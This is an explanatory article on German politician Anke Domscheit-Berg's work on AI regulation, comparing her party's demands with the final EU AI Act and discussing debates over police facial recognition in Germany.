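# Anke Domscheit-Berg on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and digital rights

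## Her career and the powers of an opposition member

Anke Domscheit-Berg (born 17 February 1968) is a German politician, publicist and open-government campaigner. From October 2017 to March 2025 she held a seat in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, for the party Die Linke (The Left), and spoke for it on digital policy. Her work on artificial intelligence there had three parts: her party's demands during the European Union's negotiations on its AI Act, a motion to ban facial recognition in public places, and written questions about the federal government's own use of AI. Die Linke was in opposition throughout that time, so it could ask questions, make proposals and object, but could not pass anything without votes from other parties.

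She grew up in Müncheberg in East Germany and began a course in textile art in 1987. *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, her profile in the Zeitzeugenbüro's directory of witnesses to East German history, lists the Stasi, the secret police, among the subjects she speaks on. After reunification she worked as a travel agent, took degrees in business, and became a consultant at Accenture and then McKinsey. From 2008 to 2011 she worked at Microsoft Germany, where, according to the London Speaker Bureau, she was Director Government Relations and also responsible for "innovative government programs". She was a lobbyist who also promoted the use of the web in public administration. Years later she asked ministers about their contacts with Microsoft's lobbyists.

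She began campaigning while still at the company. In 2009 she started the Government 2.0 Camp, a conference on opening up public administration, and she co-founded the network that grew out of it. The central demand was open data, meaning that authorities should publish their data online, licence-free and machine-readable, unless the data are personal or bear on security. The exception matters as much as the rule, because officials must account to the public for what they do, while citizens owe officials no such account. The German phrase *der gläserne Bürger*, the citizen made of glass, describes the reverse, in which citizens are transparent to the state. In her parliamentary work, the demand for open government leads to her questions about the government's own AI, and the exception for personal data leads to her opposition to facial recognition.

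Her husband, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, had been a spokesman for WikiLeaks, the platform for leaked documents. In 2010 she welcomed its aim of making governments transparent, but she did not support publishing everything and appealed to the conscience of those who publish secrets. She later wrote *Mauern einreißen!* ("Tear down walls!", 2014), whose subtitle is about her belief that people can change the world, and *Ein bisschen gleich ist nicht genug!* (2015), about equality between women and men, her other long-standing cause.

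Domscheit-Berg belonged to the Greens until 2012, then joined the Pirate Party, which had grown out of disputes over copyright and internet freedom. She chaired its Brandenburg branch for a year, ran unsuccessfully for the Bundestag in 2013 and the European Parliament in 2014, and left the party in September 2014. In 2017 she worked part-time for Petra Sitte, a Linke member of the Bundestag, and that autumn she won a seat on the Linke's Brandenburg list without being a party member. She waited until April 2021 to join, after the party had given her a top place on its next list, because she did not want joining to look like a tactic.

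She did not stand again in 2025. In *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, an interview that the German computer magazine c't published as she left parliament, she argued that nobody should serve more than two terms because overworked members lose touch with life outside.

### Her committee posts and the inquiry on AI

In her first term she was Die Linke's *Obfrau*, or lead member, on the Digital Agenda committee, where she and Sitte held two of the 21 seats. The committee had little formal power. The German Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021) shows that it took the lead on only four papers in four years, all of them strategy documents from the federal government or the European Commission. The committee took note of all four on the same day in May 2021. Otherwise it used its right to choose its own subjects. In 85 meetings, it questioned ministers, talked to Facebook and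 Google, and held eleven public hearings and expert discussions. One hearing, on digital violence against women, also covered a motion from Die Linke.

A small party could have some influence through hearings, because it could help decide who spoke. Domscheit-Berg told c't that she saw herself as the long arm of civil society in parliament and invited experts from circles such as the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, and the GFF, which goes to court over civil rights. After the 2021 election, a new Digital Committee took over. The German Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists her and Sitte as Die Linke's two full members there as well.

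She was also a deputy member of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, which ran from 2018 to 2020. An inquiry commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) brings together members of parliament and outside experts to study a subject before there is a bill. This one had 19 of each. It held 94 meetings and produced about 800 pages, with 71 dissenting opinions, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two of its members who compiled extracts for trade unionists. The Bundestag published the report as document 19/23700 in October 2020.

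Its most precise passage on public bodies is a legal argument that Schröder and Röspel reprint. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, guarantees that a court can review what the state does to a person. Where the law gives an official discretion, a court can review the decision only if it knows the reasons for it. Neural networks, as they stood in 2020, did not provide these reasons. An authority therefore could not use them for discretionary decisions. It could fully automate a decision only where a statute expressly allowed this and fixed in advance what the authority must do when certain conditions were met.

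Software that only advises an official is harder to classify legally, and no statute covered it. The commission said that if officials typically follow the software's recommendations, the recommendation itself burdens the citizen, and using the software may need a basis in law. It was not known whether officials do follow them, so the commission asked for research. This seems the right question, since requiring a human to decide does little if the human always agrees with the software.

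The other recommendations for the state are broader. In the English summary that the German Bundestag (2020) issued, they include:

- regular checks for discrimination wherever fundamental rights are at stake, for instance in access to social benefits, covering both the machine's result and the human's final decision
- enough information for anyone affected by an AI-based decision to be able to challenge it
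- a test of proportionality, and not only of cost and benefit, before the police or other security bodies use AI
- public procurement as a lever against dependence on providers from outside the EU.

The commission also wanted the government to keep working for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It could not agree on whether the law should sort AI systems into risk classes in advance. Half a year later, the European Commission proposed a law that would do so.

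The summary records one dissent from Die Linke, on the chapter about business and work, signed by Sitte, her colleague Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo. Domscheit-Berg did not sign it, so it can't be taken as her view. The chapter puts start-ups at the centre of economic policy, but it also recommends that humans keep making personnel decisions and that co-determination, the German system that gives employees a say in how their workplace is run, be strengthened. The report was not especially far from the left on labour questions. Lothar Schröder, who represented the trade unions on the commission, checked it against 21 demands of the service union ver.di and found 15 fully met, including a ban on autonomous weapons. He found only two entirely unmet, state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers.

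### What a motion and a question can do

A motion (*Antrag*) is a text asking the Bundestag to take a position or to call on the government to act. A parliamentary group or five percent of the members can table one. The Bundestag normally refers it to a committee, which recommends accepting or rejecting it, and then the full Bundestag votes. A motion does not create law even if it passes. The governing parties vote down almost all opposition motions, but the opposition gets a debate in which the other parties have to say where they stand.

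Motions carry a little more weight when they concern European law. Under Article 23(3) of the Basic Law, the government must let the Bundestag state its position before taking part in EU lawmaking, and must take that position into account when it negotiates. Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues used this route for their demands on the AI Act in *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (2023). But the government has to take a position into account only if the Bundestag adopts it, and the procedure is slow. They tabled the motion on 22 June 2023. The committee's recommendation, published in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (German Bundestag, 2023), is dated 14 November, less than a month before the negotiators in Brussels reached their deal.

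The minor interpellation (*Kleine Anfrage*) is probably the better tool for a small party because it needs no majority. A group sends the government a list of questions, the government has to answer in writing, in principle within two weeks, and the Bundestag publishes the answers. Ministers can still withhold or classify information, for example on grounds of national security. They risk little more than some bad press if they answer evasively, and even a good answer doesn't oblige them to change anything.

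An opposition member can use questions to the government to check its promises against figures. The coalition that took office in 2021 had promised that software it commissioned would, as a rule, be open source, with code that anyone may inspect and reuse. Domscheit-Berg told c't that, according to the answers to her questions, this had happened in 0.5 percent of cases. She also said her years of asking had contributed to better reporting on the sustainability of federal IT. This is her own account and would be hard to prove, since governments seldom explain what prompted their decisions. She said that, as an opposition politician, she could not point to a law she had got passed.

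The order of names on these documents helps to show whose work they are. Those mainly responsible usually come first, and the other signatories follow in alphabetical order. The AI Act motion lists Domscheit-Berg second, directly after Sitte and out of alphabetical order. *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (Sitte, Gohlke and colleagues), a set of questions about the same negotiations, lists her fifth, in the alphabetical part, so there is little basis for calling those questions hers.

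In the winter of 2023–24 Die Linke temporarily lost these tools. A full parliamentary group (*Fraktion*) needs five percent of the members, which then meant 37. In October 2023 Sahra Wagenknecht and nine others left the party to found their own, and 28 remained. The Fraktion dissolved on 6 December and lost the budget that paid its staff. Until the Bundestag recognised the 28 as a *Gruppe*, a lesser status with fewer rights and less money, they could not jointly table motions or minor interpellations, and each member had only a small monthly allowance of individual questions. Recognition on 2 February 2024 restored the right to use both instruments. The timing was bad for anyone following the AI Act, because negotiators in Brussels reached a deal two days after the Fraktion dissolved, and the member states' ambassadors, including Germany's, approved the final text on the day the Bundestag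 recognised the Gruppe.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689, in German *KI-Verordnung*) regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk systems, in fields like employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but their makers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency duties apply to things like chatbots and deepfakes, and most other uses face few new rules. General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, have their own chapter, with extra duties for the most powerful. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The member states settled their position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the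 Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The AI Act applies in stages, and in 2026 the EU changed the dates for some of them. The Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as reasons that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check those companies.

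| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Two further bans | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

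The two further bans cover AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites them in objecting to the common summary that the EU "delayed" the Act, and adds that nothing already in force was rolled back. That second claim is slightly too strong, because since February 2025 companies and authorities had been required to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, and under the amended text they only have to take measures to support that. Still, the delay is the larger change, and it applies to the state as well as business. The National Law Review notes that the later date for stand-alone systems covers law enforcement, so the high-risk duties will not apply to police forces and the firms that supply them until December 2027.

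## Demands on the EU AI Act

Die Linke's motion of June 2023 listed eleven points for the federal government to argue for in the trilogue, the closing negotiations on the AI Act between the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission. Domscheit-Berg was the second signatory after Sitte and shared responsibility for the demands, though nothing shows which of them she drafted. ChatGPT had come out barely seven months before the motion, and the Commission had written its draft of the Act without such systems in mind.

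### The eleven demands and the final text

Three demands would have changed how the high-risk class works. A supervisory authority would check every high-risk system before it went on sale. All systems in the class would count as equally risky. The duties for high-risk systems would also apply to foundation models (the 2023 term for general-purpose AI models), chatbots and other multi-purpose systems.

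Three other demands would have helped people who encounter AI or are affected by its decisions. Anyone publishing AI-generated content would have to label it unmistakably. The law would definitively settle whether the provider (who develops a system and puts it on the market) or the deployer (who uses it) is responsible for compliance. People affected by a fully or partly automated decision could have a human review it, see the personal data used to make it, and learn what circumstances would have led to a decision in their favor.

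Two of the eleven demands were lists of bans. The last three concerned time limits on tests, the exemption for research, and the European Parliament's environmental proposals. The table compares all the demands with the Act the EU adopted in 2024. A sandbox is a trial setting supervised by an authority.

| Demand | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| An authority checks high-risk systems before sale | Not met | Makers of most stand-alone systems check themselves (Art. 43) |
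| No gradations within the high-risk class | Not met | Systems in a listed field can escape the class if they pose no significant risk (Art. 6) |
| General-purpose models treated as high-risk | Not met | A separate set of duties (Arts. 51–55) |
| Clear labels on generated content, unless purely private | Partly met | Machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes and some texts (Art. 50) |
| Responsibility fixed permanently on provider or deployer | Partly met | Both roles defined (Art. 3), but a deployer can become a provider (Art. 25) |
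| Human review, explanation and access to data | Partly met | A right to an explanation for most listed high-risk uses (Art. 86) |
| No biometric identification or categorisation in public, no emotion recognition | Partly met | Narrower bans with exceptions (Art. 5) |
| No assessment of schoolchildren, covert election influence or crime prediction | Partly met | Some crime prediction banned (Art. 5); assessing pupils and influencing votes mostly high-risk (Annex III) |
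| Time limits on sandboxes and real-world tests | Met | Limits that authorities or testers can extend (Arts. 57, 58, 60) |
| No research exemption once outsiders can use a system | Partly met | Exemption only for systems whose sole purpose is research (Art. 2) |
| Parliament's environmental demands | Partly met | Developers document the energy use of general-purpose models (Art. 53); voluntary codes (Art. 95) |

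The points that succeeded can't be attributed to the motion. The European Parliament, which took part in the negotiations, had adopted its own position eight days earlier, with similar demands on several of those points.

Some of the demands that were "partly met" still differ widely from the Act, including the one on labelling. The motion would have covered all generated content that reaches the public, whoever posts it. The Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who makes a deepfake as a hobby need not label it. In the minor interpellation of July 2023, which Domscheit-Berg co-signed, Sitte and colleagues had asked how the government would deal with disinformation from private individuals and with people who avoid the label by calling their content art or satire. The final Act requires disclosure for satirical deepfakes, but lets the maker do it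 discreetly enough not to spoil the work.

The right to human review has a similar gap. European data protection law already lets people demand human intervention when a decision is fully automated. Their rights are much less clear when an official approves a machine's recommendation, and the interpellation asked which law would close that gap. The AI Act does so only in part. Someone refused a benefit in this way can ask what part the software played and what the main reasons were, but the Act gives no right to have a second person look at the case.

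The Act bans software that assesses a person's risk of offending based solely on a profile or personality traits. Software that forecasts where burglaries are likely is generally still legal. Schools may use AI to grade pupils if the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but they may not use it to read pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

Only the three demands about the high-risk class itself failed outright. For most uses on the Act's list, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider examines its own system and declares that it complies. Outside testing bodies check many products that already needed them, such as medical devices, and some biometric systems. Something like the motion's model survives only for police biometric systems that need an outside check, which a supervisory authority carries out.

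### The committee debate of November 2023

The plenary debated the motion on 6 July 2023 and referred it to the Digital Committee, which took it up on 8 November. Sitte spoke for Die Linke. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), she said she had concluded from the government's reports and its answers to her party's questions that the government was representing the internal market very well, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less so. She then ran out of the three minutes each group gets, which in the Digital Committee must also cover the answers.

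Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, replied that the Act was product regulation and therefore centred on products and business. Her description is fair, and in giving it she concedes part of Sitte's point.

Parsa Marvi of the SPD agreed with the motion on labelling, understandable explanations of AI decisions, training, and giving civil society a say in technical standards, but he called the motion as a whole "not fully thought through". He said that the government was already pressing for transparency on energy use and that the motion did too little on copyright. Sitte and colleagues had asked for a review of the German rules on text and data mining and for a workable way for artists to opt out. Marvi wanted the AI Act itself to make developers disclose their use of protected works, which was more regulation than Die Linke had asked for on this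 point. The final Act requires a public summary of the training content.

For Tabea Rößner of the Greens, the deciding issue was foundation models, which Marvi did not mention. She shared the SPD's view of the motion's good points and largely agreed with banning emotion recognition and facial recognition in public places. But she thought treating every foundation model as high-risk went too far, and she wanted a more flexible approach that could adapt to later developments.

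Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU argued that risk depends on the use. She cited a project in southern Germany that uses emotion recognition with autistic children, which she did not want treated like emotion recognition by the police. Her example is a good objection to the motion's ban on emotion recognition, which allowed no exceptions. The final Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, and exempts medical uses.

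Kemmer was less fair to the demand for equal treatment within the high-risk class. She took it to mean that an application would fall into the same category regardless of context. The interpellation suggests a narrower aim. The member states wanted to exempt systems from the class if their influence on a decision was insignificant, and Sitte and colleagues asked how the government defined "insignificant". They also asked who would determine the harms and risks of such systems, and by what procedure. This is a reasonable question because under the final Act the provider makes the first assessment and must document its reasons, though an authority can overrule it later.

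Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology. He said nobody could develop foundation models in Europe any more if they counted as high-risk. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD objected to costs for small companies and to a new authority. All five other groups voted to recommend rejecting the motion. According to the Bundestag's committee report, the groups voted the same way in the legal affairs committee on the same day.

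Funke-Kaiser's prediction went too far. At a hearing a year earlier, Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI had reminded the committee that high-risk AI remains legal and only has to meet higher standards (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung*, 2022). The cost of meeting them is a more serious worry. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told the same hearing that the draft would tend to weaken his firm. He said that Amazon can hire whole teams to write documentation, and that big companies favour regulation partly because it protects them from younger rivals.

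The motion draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. It argues that strict duties are reasonable because the providers of generative AI have the greatest technical means to comply. Both claims can be true, since a duty that Microsoft or Google could easily afford may still keep a company like Aleph Alpha out of the market. The motion offers no lighter rule for smaller developers. The Act partly provides one by reserving its heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

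### One model, a recipe and a job application

Suppose a company develops a language model and two other firms build on it. One sells an app that suggests recipes, and the other sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates.

Under the motion, the developer has all the high-risk duties before either product exists. It has to manage risks, examine its training data, document the model, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and then an authority has to approve the result. The cooking app therefore uses a model that has gone through the full procedure, although the app is unlikely to cause serious harm. The ranking software is itself high-risk, so an authority checks that too.

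Under the Act, the developer must document the model, give the two firms the information they need to build on it, respect copyright and publish the summary of its training content. If the training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and the developer must also test for these, reduce them and report serious incidents. The cooking app's maker must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and has few other duties. The ranking software counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the list. Its maker has the full set of duties but checks its own compliance. The employer must assign a competent person to oversee the software, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation.

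So far the Act's rule looks better. It focuses effort on uses that can hurt people, and it avoids a practical problem with the motion. Managing risks means listing what can go wrong in the intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Under the motion, the developer would have to consider recipes, job applications and thousands of other uses, and an authority would have to judge whether it had considered enough of them.

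The comparison changes if the employer uses an ordinary chatbot instead of special software, for example if a personnel manager pastes in fifty applications and asks for the best five. The employer then probably becomes the system's provider under Article 25, with all the provider's duties, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The employer can hardly fulfil these duties, since it knows almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. Sitte asked the government in November 2023 at what point responsibility for systems like ChatGPT passes from the provider to the user, and got no answer in that session. The interpellation had raised the same problem for schools that use ChatGPT in lessons.

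The motion identified a real weakness in the Act here, but classifying every model as high-risk seems a clumsy remedy. The demand to assign responsibility in advance addresses the problem more directly, although assigning it "permanently" is too rigid when a firm retrains a model for its own purposes.

Christmann explained in a Bundestag session on 15 November 2023 that the government wanted to separate the development of models from their use, with transparency rules for development and the Act's main duties for use. Joana Cotar, a member without a group, confronted her with AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were sabotaging the rules on general-purpose AI to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann answered that the government wanted a quick agreement and the best conditions for developers in Europe. That doesn't really refute the charge.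 The final Act keeps the separation, but its duties for the most powerful models go well beyond transparency.

### What Domscheit-Berg said herself

Domscheit-Berg's own contributions in committee were mostly questions, more often about the state and its citizens than about AI companies. At the September 2022 hearing, she asked whether AI used by public bodies should generally count as high-risk if it affects people's rights or critical infrastructure. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for fundamental rights in the use of AI, agreed that authorities bear a special responsibility, but said one can hardly determine the risk of a whole category in advance. She preferred assessing each use before and during deployment, along with a public register.

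Domscheit-Berg then asked whether the law should regulate public-sector AI separately. Müller saw advantages in this, but private firms build many of the systems that authorities use, so the two sectors would be hard to separate. She was more worried about a blanket exemption for national security, which the member states were discussing at the time and which the final Act contains.

In May 2024 Domscheit-Berg heard a similar view from Müller's colleague Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, who said that risk never arises in an AI system as such, only in its concrete use, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, was on Domscheit-Berg's side of the debate, but this view is close to Kemmer's argument against the motion. AlgorithmWatch concluded from it that the state should disclose more of its systems, while the CDU/CSU concluded that the law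 should impose fewer duties. They hardly disagreed on the principle itself, which makes the motion's treatment of foundation models look more isolated than a vote along party lines would suggest.

Domscheit-Berg made her clearest statement on the high-risk list on 15 November 2023, when the committee discussed a rival motion from the CDU/CSU. She objected that the motion would weaken data protection and fundamental rights and lower the requirements on risk assessment and sustainability. In particular, she said it would take systems for job advertisements out of the high-risk class, although people had already found risks of discrimination in practice. Die Linke voted with the coalition against the motion. The final Act includes targeted job advertising on the high-risk list, as she wanted.

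In the same session she brought up the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had agreed two weeks earlier at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. She asked whether the government, having accepted the risks the declaration describes, still opposed safety checks by outside parties before high-risk systems go on sale. Christmann said that it did, because self-checking was a basic principle of the Act. Her argument has a gap, since the declaration deals mainly with the dangers of the most capable general models, while the Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring. Domscheit-Berg's argument is stronger if one accepts her party's demand to treat those models as high-risk.

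She used the declaration to argue for product checks and did not take up its more dramatic warnings. No statements by her turned up in the records of these three committee sessions on human extinction, loss of control over AI, deepfakes or the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The motion and the interpellation, both led by Sitte, are the closest guide to her position on generative AI and its large providers. She may well have spoken about these topics elsewhere, so their absence from these records is weak evidence of what she thought.

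### The German supervisory authority

The EU let each member state decide who would enforce most of the Act. The motion called on the government to name at least one national authority and give it enough money to check high-risk systems before sale. Marvi called this premature while the Act's final form was unknown. Christmann wanted each sector's existing authorities to do the work, to avoid bottlenecks.

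By the May 2024 hearing on national implementation, most experts wanted a stronger central authority. Robert Kilian, who runs a company that tests AI systems, cited data protection, where founders had told him that the authorities in Berlin and Hamburg were more demanding than those in Bavaria. He suggested giving the role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy. Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations also leaned towards the agency and asked for a single office to handle a complaint from start to finish. The governance expert Lajla Fetic said that whichever body was chosen needed independence, a budget in the millions and staff who understood both human rights and software.

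As the only speaker for a Gruppe, Domscheit-Berg had half the speaking time of the full parliamentary groups. She used it to talk about biometric identification and a register of the AI that the state uses, and asked nothing about the authority.

Kilian Groß of the European Commission told the hearing that member states may restrict how people use AI in some areas, but may not add national conditions for putting an AI product on the market, because this would split the internal market. Once the trilogue had settled on self-checking, Germany could therefore no longer require an authority to check AI products before sale, however well it funded that authority.

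The Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Germany missed the deadline. By then the coalition had broken up, and Domscheit-Berg was no longer a member of the newly elected Bundestag. On 11 June 2026 the Bundestag passed the implementing law, which gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency and leaves existing supervisors in charge of sectors such as finance. Germany now has the national authority that the motion asked for, but for most high-risk systems its work will begin only after the product is on sale.

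## Facial recognition, police data analysis and private messages

Die Linke's 2023 motion asked for a ban on biometric identification in public, but the final AI Act banned it only with exceptions. The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024. A week later, Domscheit-Berg tabled a motion solely on biometric identification in public. Her name comes first this time, so the text is more clearly hers than anything her party tabled on the Act as a whole.

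The motion deals with remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their face, gait, voice or other bodily features with a database. Software can do this while a camera is running (real-time identification) or later from stored footage (retrospective identification). The Act treats the two very differently, and most of the motion argues against that distinction.

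### The argument of her motion

The Act in principle forbids the police to use real-time identification in public places, but Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anonymität erhalten* that the exceptions leave hardly any of the ban in place. Police may look for someone merely suspected of a crime, and a judge can approve the search afterwards.

The rules on stored footage are looser, since the police need no approval to identify a suspect for the first time. The Act also doesn't define when "later" begins. Police could therefore film a demonstration, wait a short while and search the recording under the looser rules. Either way, the cameras also record people who have nothing to do with the crime, and software may still identify them years later. The signatories expect people who know this to feel watched and to hold back from using their rights, for example at demonstrations.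 They also expect the police to install more cameras and store more footage, because the new uses will make both more attractive.

The motion called on the government to draft a law banning automated remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in public places, and to work for an EU-wide moratorium on both real-time and retrospective remote identification.

AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), an open letter to the Bundestag from the day of the European vote, had made a similar argument about the exceptions. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues added the political argument that a ban would have carried out the government's programme, because the traffic-light coalition had rejected biometric recording for surveillance in its coalition agreement. Several coalition members had also publicly called for stricter national rules.

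The motion did not lead to a ban. It is unclear whether the Bundestag voted on it. If it did not, the motion lapsed when the legislative term ended in March 2025.

### A march at noon, a search at one

Suppose the police film a march at noon, and the film shows a man throwing a bottle that badly injures someone.

The motion leaves out the conditions that Article 5 sets for police to use software to find him in the crowd during the march. His offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years and be on a list of serious crimes, which includes terrorism, murder, rape and grievous bodily injury. The bottle might qualify, but graffiti or a blocked road would not. A court or an independent authority must approve the search in advance, except in a justified emergency. In that case, police must apply within 24 hours and, if refused, stop the search and delete everything.

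Article 5 also gives the police no powers by itself. The ban applies in full in each member state until that state passes a law allowing real-time identification. The motion's claim that hardly any ban is left is therefore too strong. Its complaint about "mere suspicion" is also weak, because police always have to look for suspects before a court has convicted them.

Suppose the police wait until one o'clock. The Act counts "limited short delays" as real-time, to stop anyone getting round the rules by waiting a few minutes. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. An hour might therefore be too short if the marchers are still in the street but long enough if they have gone home. Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues were right that the Act sets no fixed limit, though it has more of a definition than they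 acknowledged.

If the search counts as retrospective, Article 26 applies, and the motion's argument is stronger. The offence no longer has to be on the list. Police normally need approval in advance or within 48 hours, but not when they first identify a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. A film of the man throwing the bottle is such a fact, so under the Act the police could identify him without asking a judge.

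Police could not identify everyone on the march, because Article 26 of the AI Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person. The motion doesn't mention this limit, although it is the one that matters most to a peaceful marcher. But Article 26 is among the rules for high-risk AI systems that the EU has postponed to December 2027. Until then, any such limit has to come from other law, mainly data protection and criminal procedure.

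How much a search affects bystanders depends on what the police are looking for. If they compare the bottle-thrower's face with a database of known offenders, the software needs to analyse only one face from the march. If they want to know whether a wanted man was there, it has to compare his photo with every face in the crowd. Real-time identification works this way, and even a low error rate can cause problems. If 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, the police get 100 false matches and perhaps no correct ones.

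The claim about deterrence is harder to check. The signatories call the effect inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their argument needs. The Act itself states in recital 32 that real-time identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling. That is a good reason for caution, even if nobody can say how many people would stay at home.

They had a sound legal basis for a national ban on remote biometric identification, because Articles 5(5) and 26(10) both let member states pass stricter laws on it (the motion cites an Article 5(4), which doesn't match the final numbering). Neither clause mentions emotion recognition, so a ban on it would have needed a separate legal basis.

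### The case for police use

Police already compare faces by going through footage and photographs of known offenders, and they publish pictures of suspects. Software does the same work faster, and arguably harms the suspect less than a public appeal, which shows his face to the whole country. A ban without exceptions would stop police from using the software to look for an abducted child, even when hours may matter and a judge has approved it, and it is hard to see whose freedom that would protect.

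Markus Hartmann, who heads the cybercrime prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, spoke about detecting images of child abuse at a hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023). In his experience, AI is very good at checking a suspicion that investigators already have but unsuitable for creating one, because even a low error rate brings far too many innocent people to the attention of the authorities. If the same reasoning is applied to facial recognition, it would favour searching existing footage for one suspect and count against scanning everyone who enters a station.

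The motion's best answer is that exceptions tend to grow, since cameras and software bought for kidnappings can also be used for lesser crimes. There was some evidence for this prediction. At a Bundestag hearing on data protection law in June 2024, Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club described PerIS, a covert surveillance system developed for a police department in Saxony. It became more widely known only after a parliamentary inquiry, when police in other states were already using it.

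At that hearing, Eike Richter, a constitutional law expert at the Hamburg police academy, had no constitutional objection to a ban and thought the constitution might even require one. He said police were already forbidden to use remote identification unless a law allowed it, but this rule was apparently not working, so an explicit ban would be better. The headline of heise online's report on the hearing, *Data protection amendment*, overstates this as police support for a ban, since Richter did not speak for a police force.

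In its written statement, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), like Domscheit-Berg, wanted the ban to cover both real-time and retrospective matching. It conceded that a federal data protection law could bind state authorities only to a limited extent. This also makes her first demand harder to carry out, because most German police work for the states.

### The security package of 2024

According to heise online, the coalition parties agreed that they did not want to use the loopholes in the AI Act. Two months later, on 23 August 2024, a knife attacker killed three people and injured eight in Solingen. In September the coalition introduced its security package, which would have let several authorities search the internet for a person's face or voice.

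The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police were to use such searches to identify or find people and to avert dangers. Investigators could use them to find suspects and other people wanted in criminal proceedings, and the asylum office could use them to identify applicants without a valid passport. Aussiedlerbote's *Green politicians criticize facial recognition software* gives an example from the interior ministry's earlier draft, in which investigators compare videos of Islamic State members with pictures on social networks to locate them.

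The AI Act bans AI systems that build or extend face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur „Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung“* (2024) argued that the authorities would need such a system to search the whole internet for a face, and that buying the service from a company would be just as illegal. Data protection authorities in five countries had already fined Clearview AI, a company that works this way.

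AlgorithmWatch also found that the bills excluded real-time matching for pictures and video but not for voices. Nor did they stop an authority from searching a livestream, on YouTube for example, shortly after it ended. The same problem arises with footage from street cameras.

No speech or statement by Domscheit-Berg on the package turned up. Her view of it isn't clear from her motion either, because the motion called for a ban in public places and the package was about the internet. The ban as she worded it might have covered a search that started with a picture from a street camera, but probably not one that started with a passport photo.

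The coalition narrowed the bills before the vote. In *Persönliche Erklärung zum Sicherheitspaket*, Khan, a Green member, says the changes restricted face searches to the gravest offences and added data protection oversight. The FDP-Fraktion's *Infopapier zu den Änderungen im Sicherheitspaket* (2024) says that police would no longer search for witnesses and that the government would have to commission an independent evaluation. These changes dealt with how often police would search for a face, but did not explain how anyone could run the search without a forbidden database.

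On 18 October 2024 the Bundestag passed both bills. The bill with the new police powers also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and failed there the same day. According to the FDP's *Wir lassen weitere Schritte folgen* (2024), the states led by the CDU and CSU stopped it. The conservatives generally complained that the package did too little, and they did not block the bill to protect anonymity. Bavaria's minister Florian Herrmann, speaking for the Bayerische Staatskanzlei, called the package an "Unsicherheitspaket", an insecurity package. The asylum office's power survived because it was in the other bill, which did not need the Bundesrat's consent.

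### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The next government, a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, revived the plan, and a draft from the interior ministry was known by the summer of 2025. The Chaos Computer Club objected in *Alle werden überwacht* (2025) that the draft would let the BKA and the Federal Police compare wanted people's biometric data with the entire public internet, including social media and public chat groups. That summer, Hesse introduced real-time face recognition around Frankfurt's main station, the first regular use of the technology in Germany.

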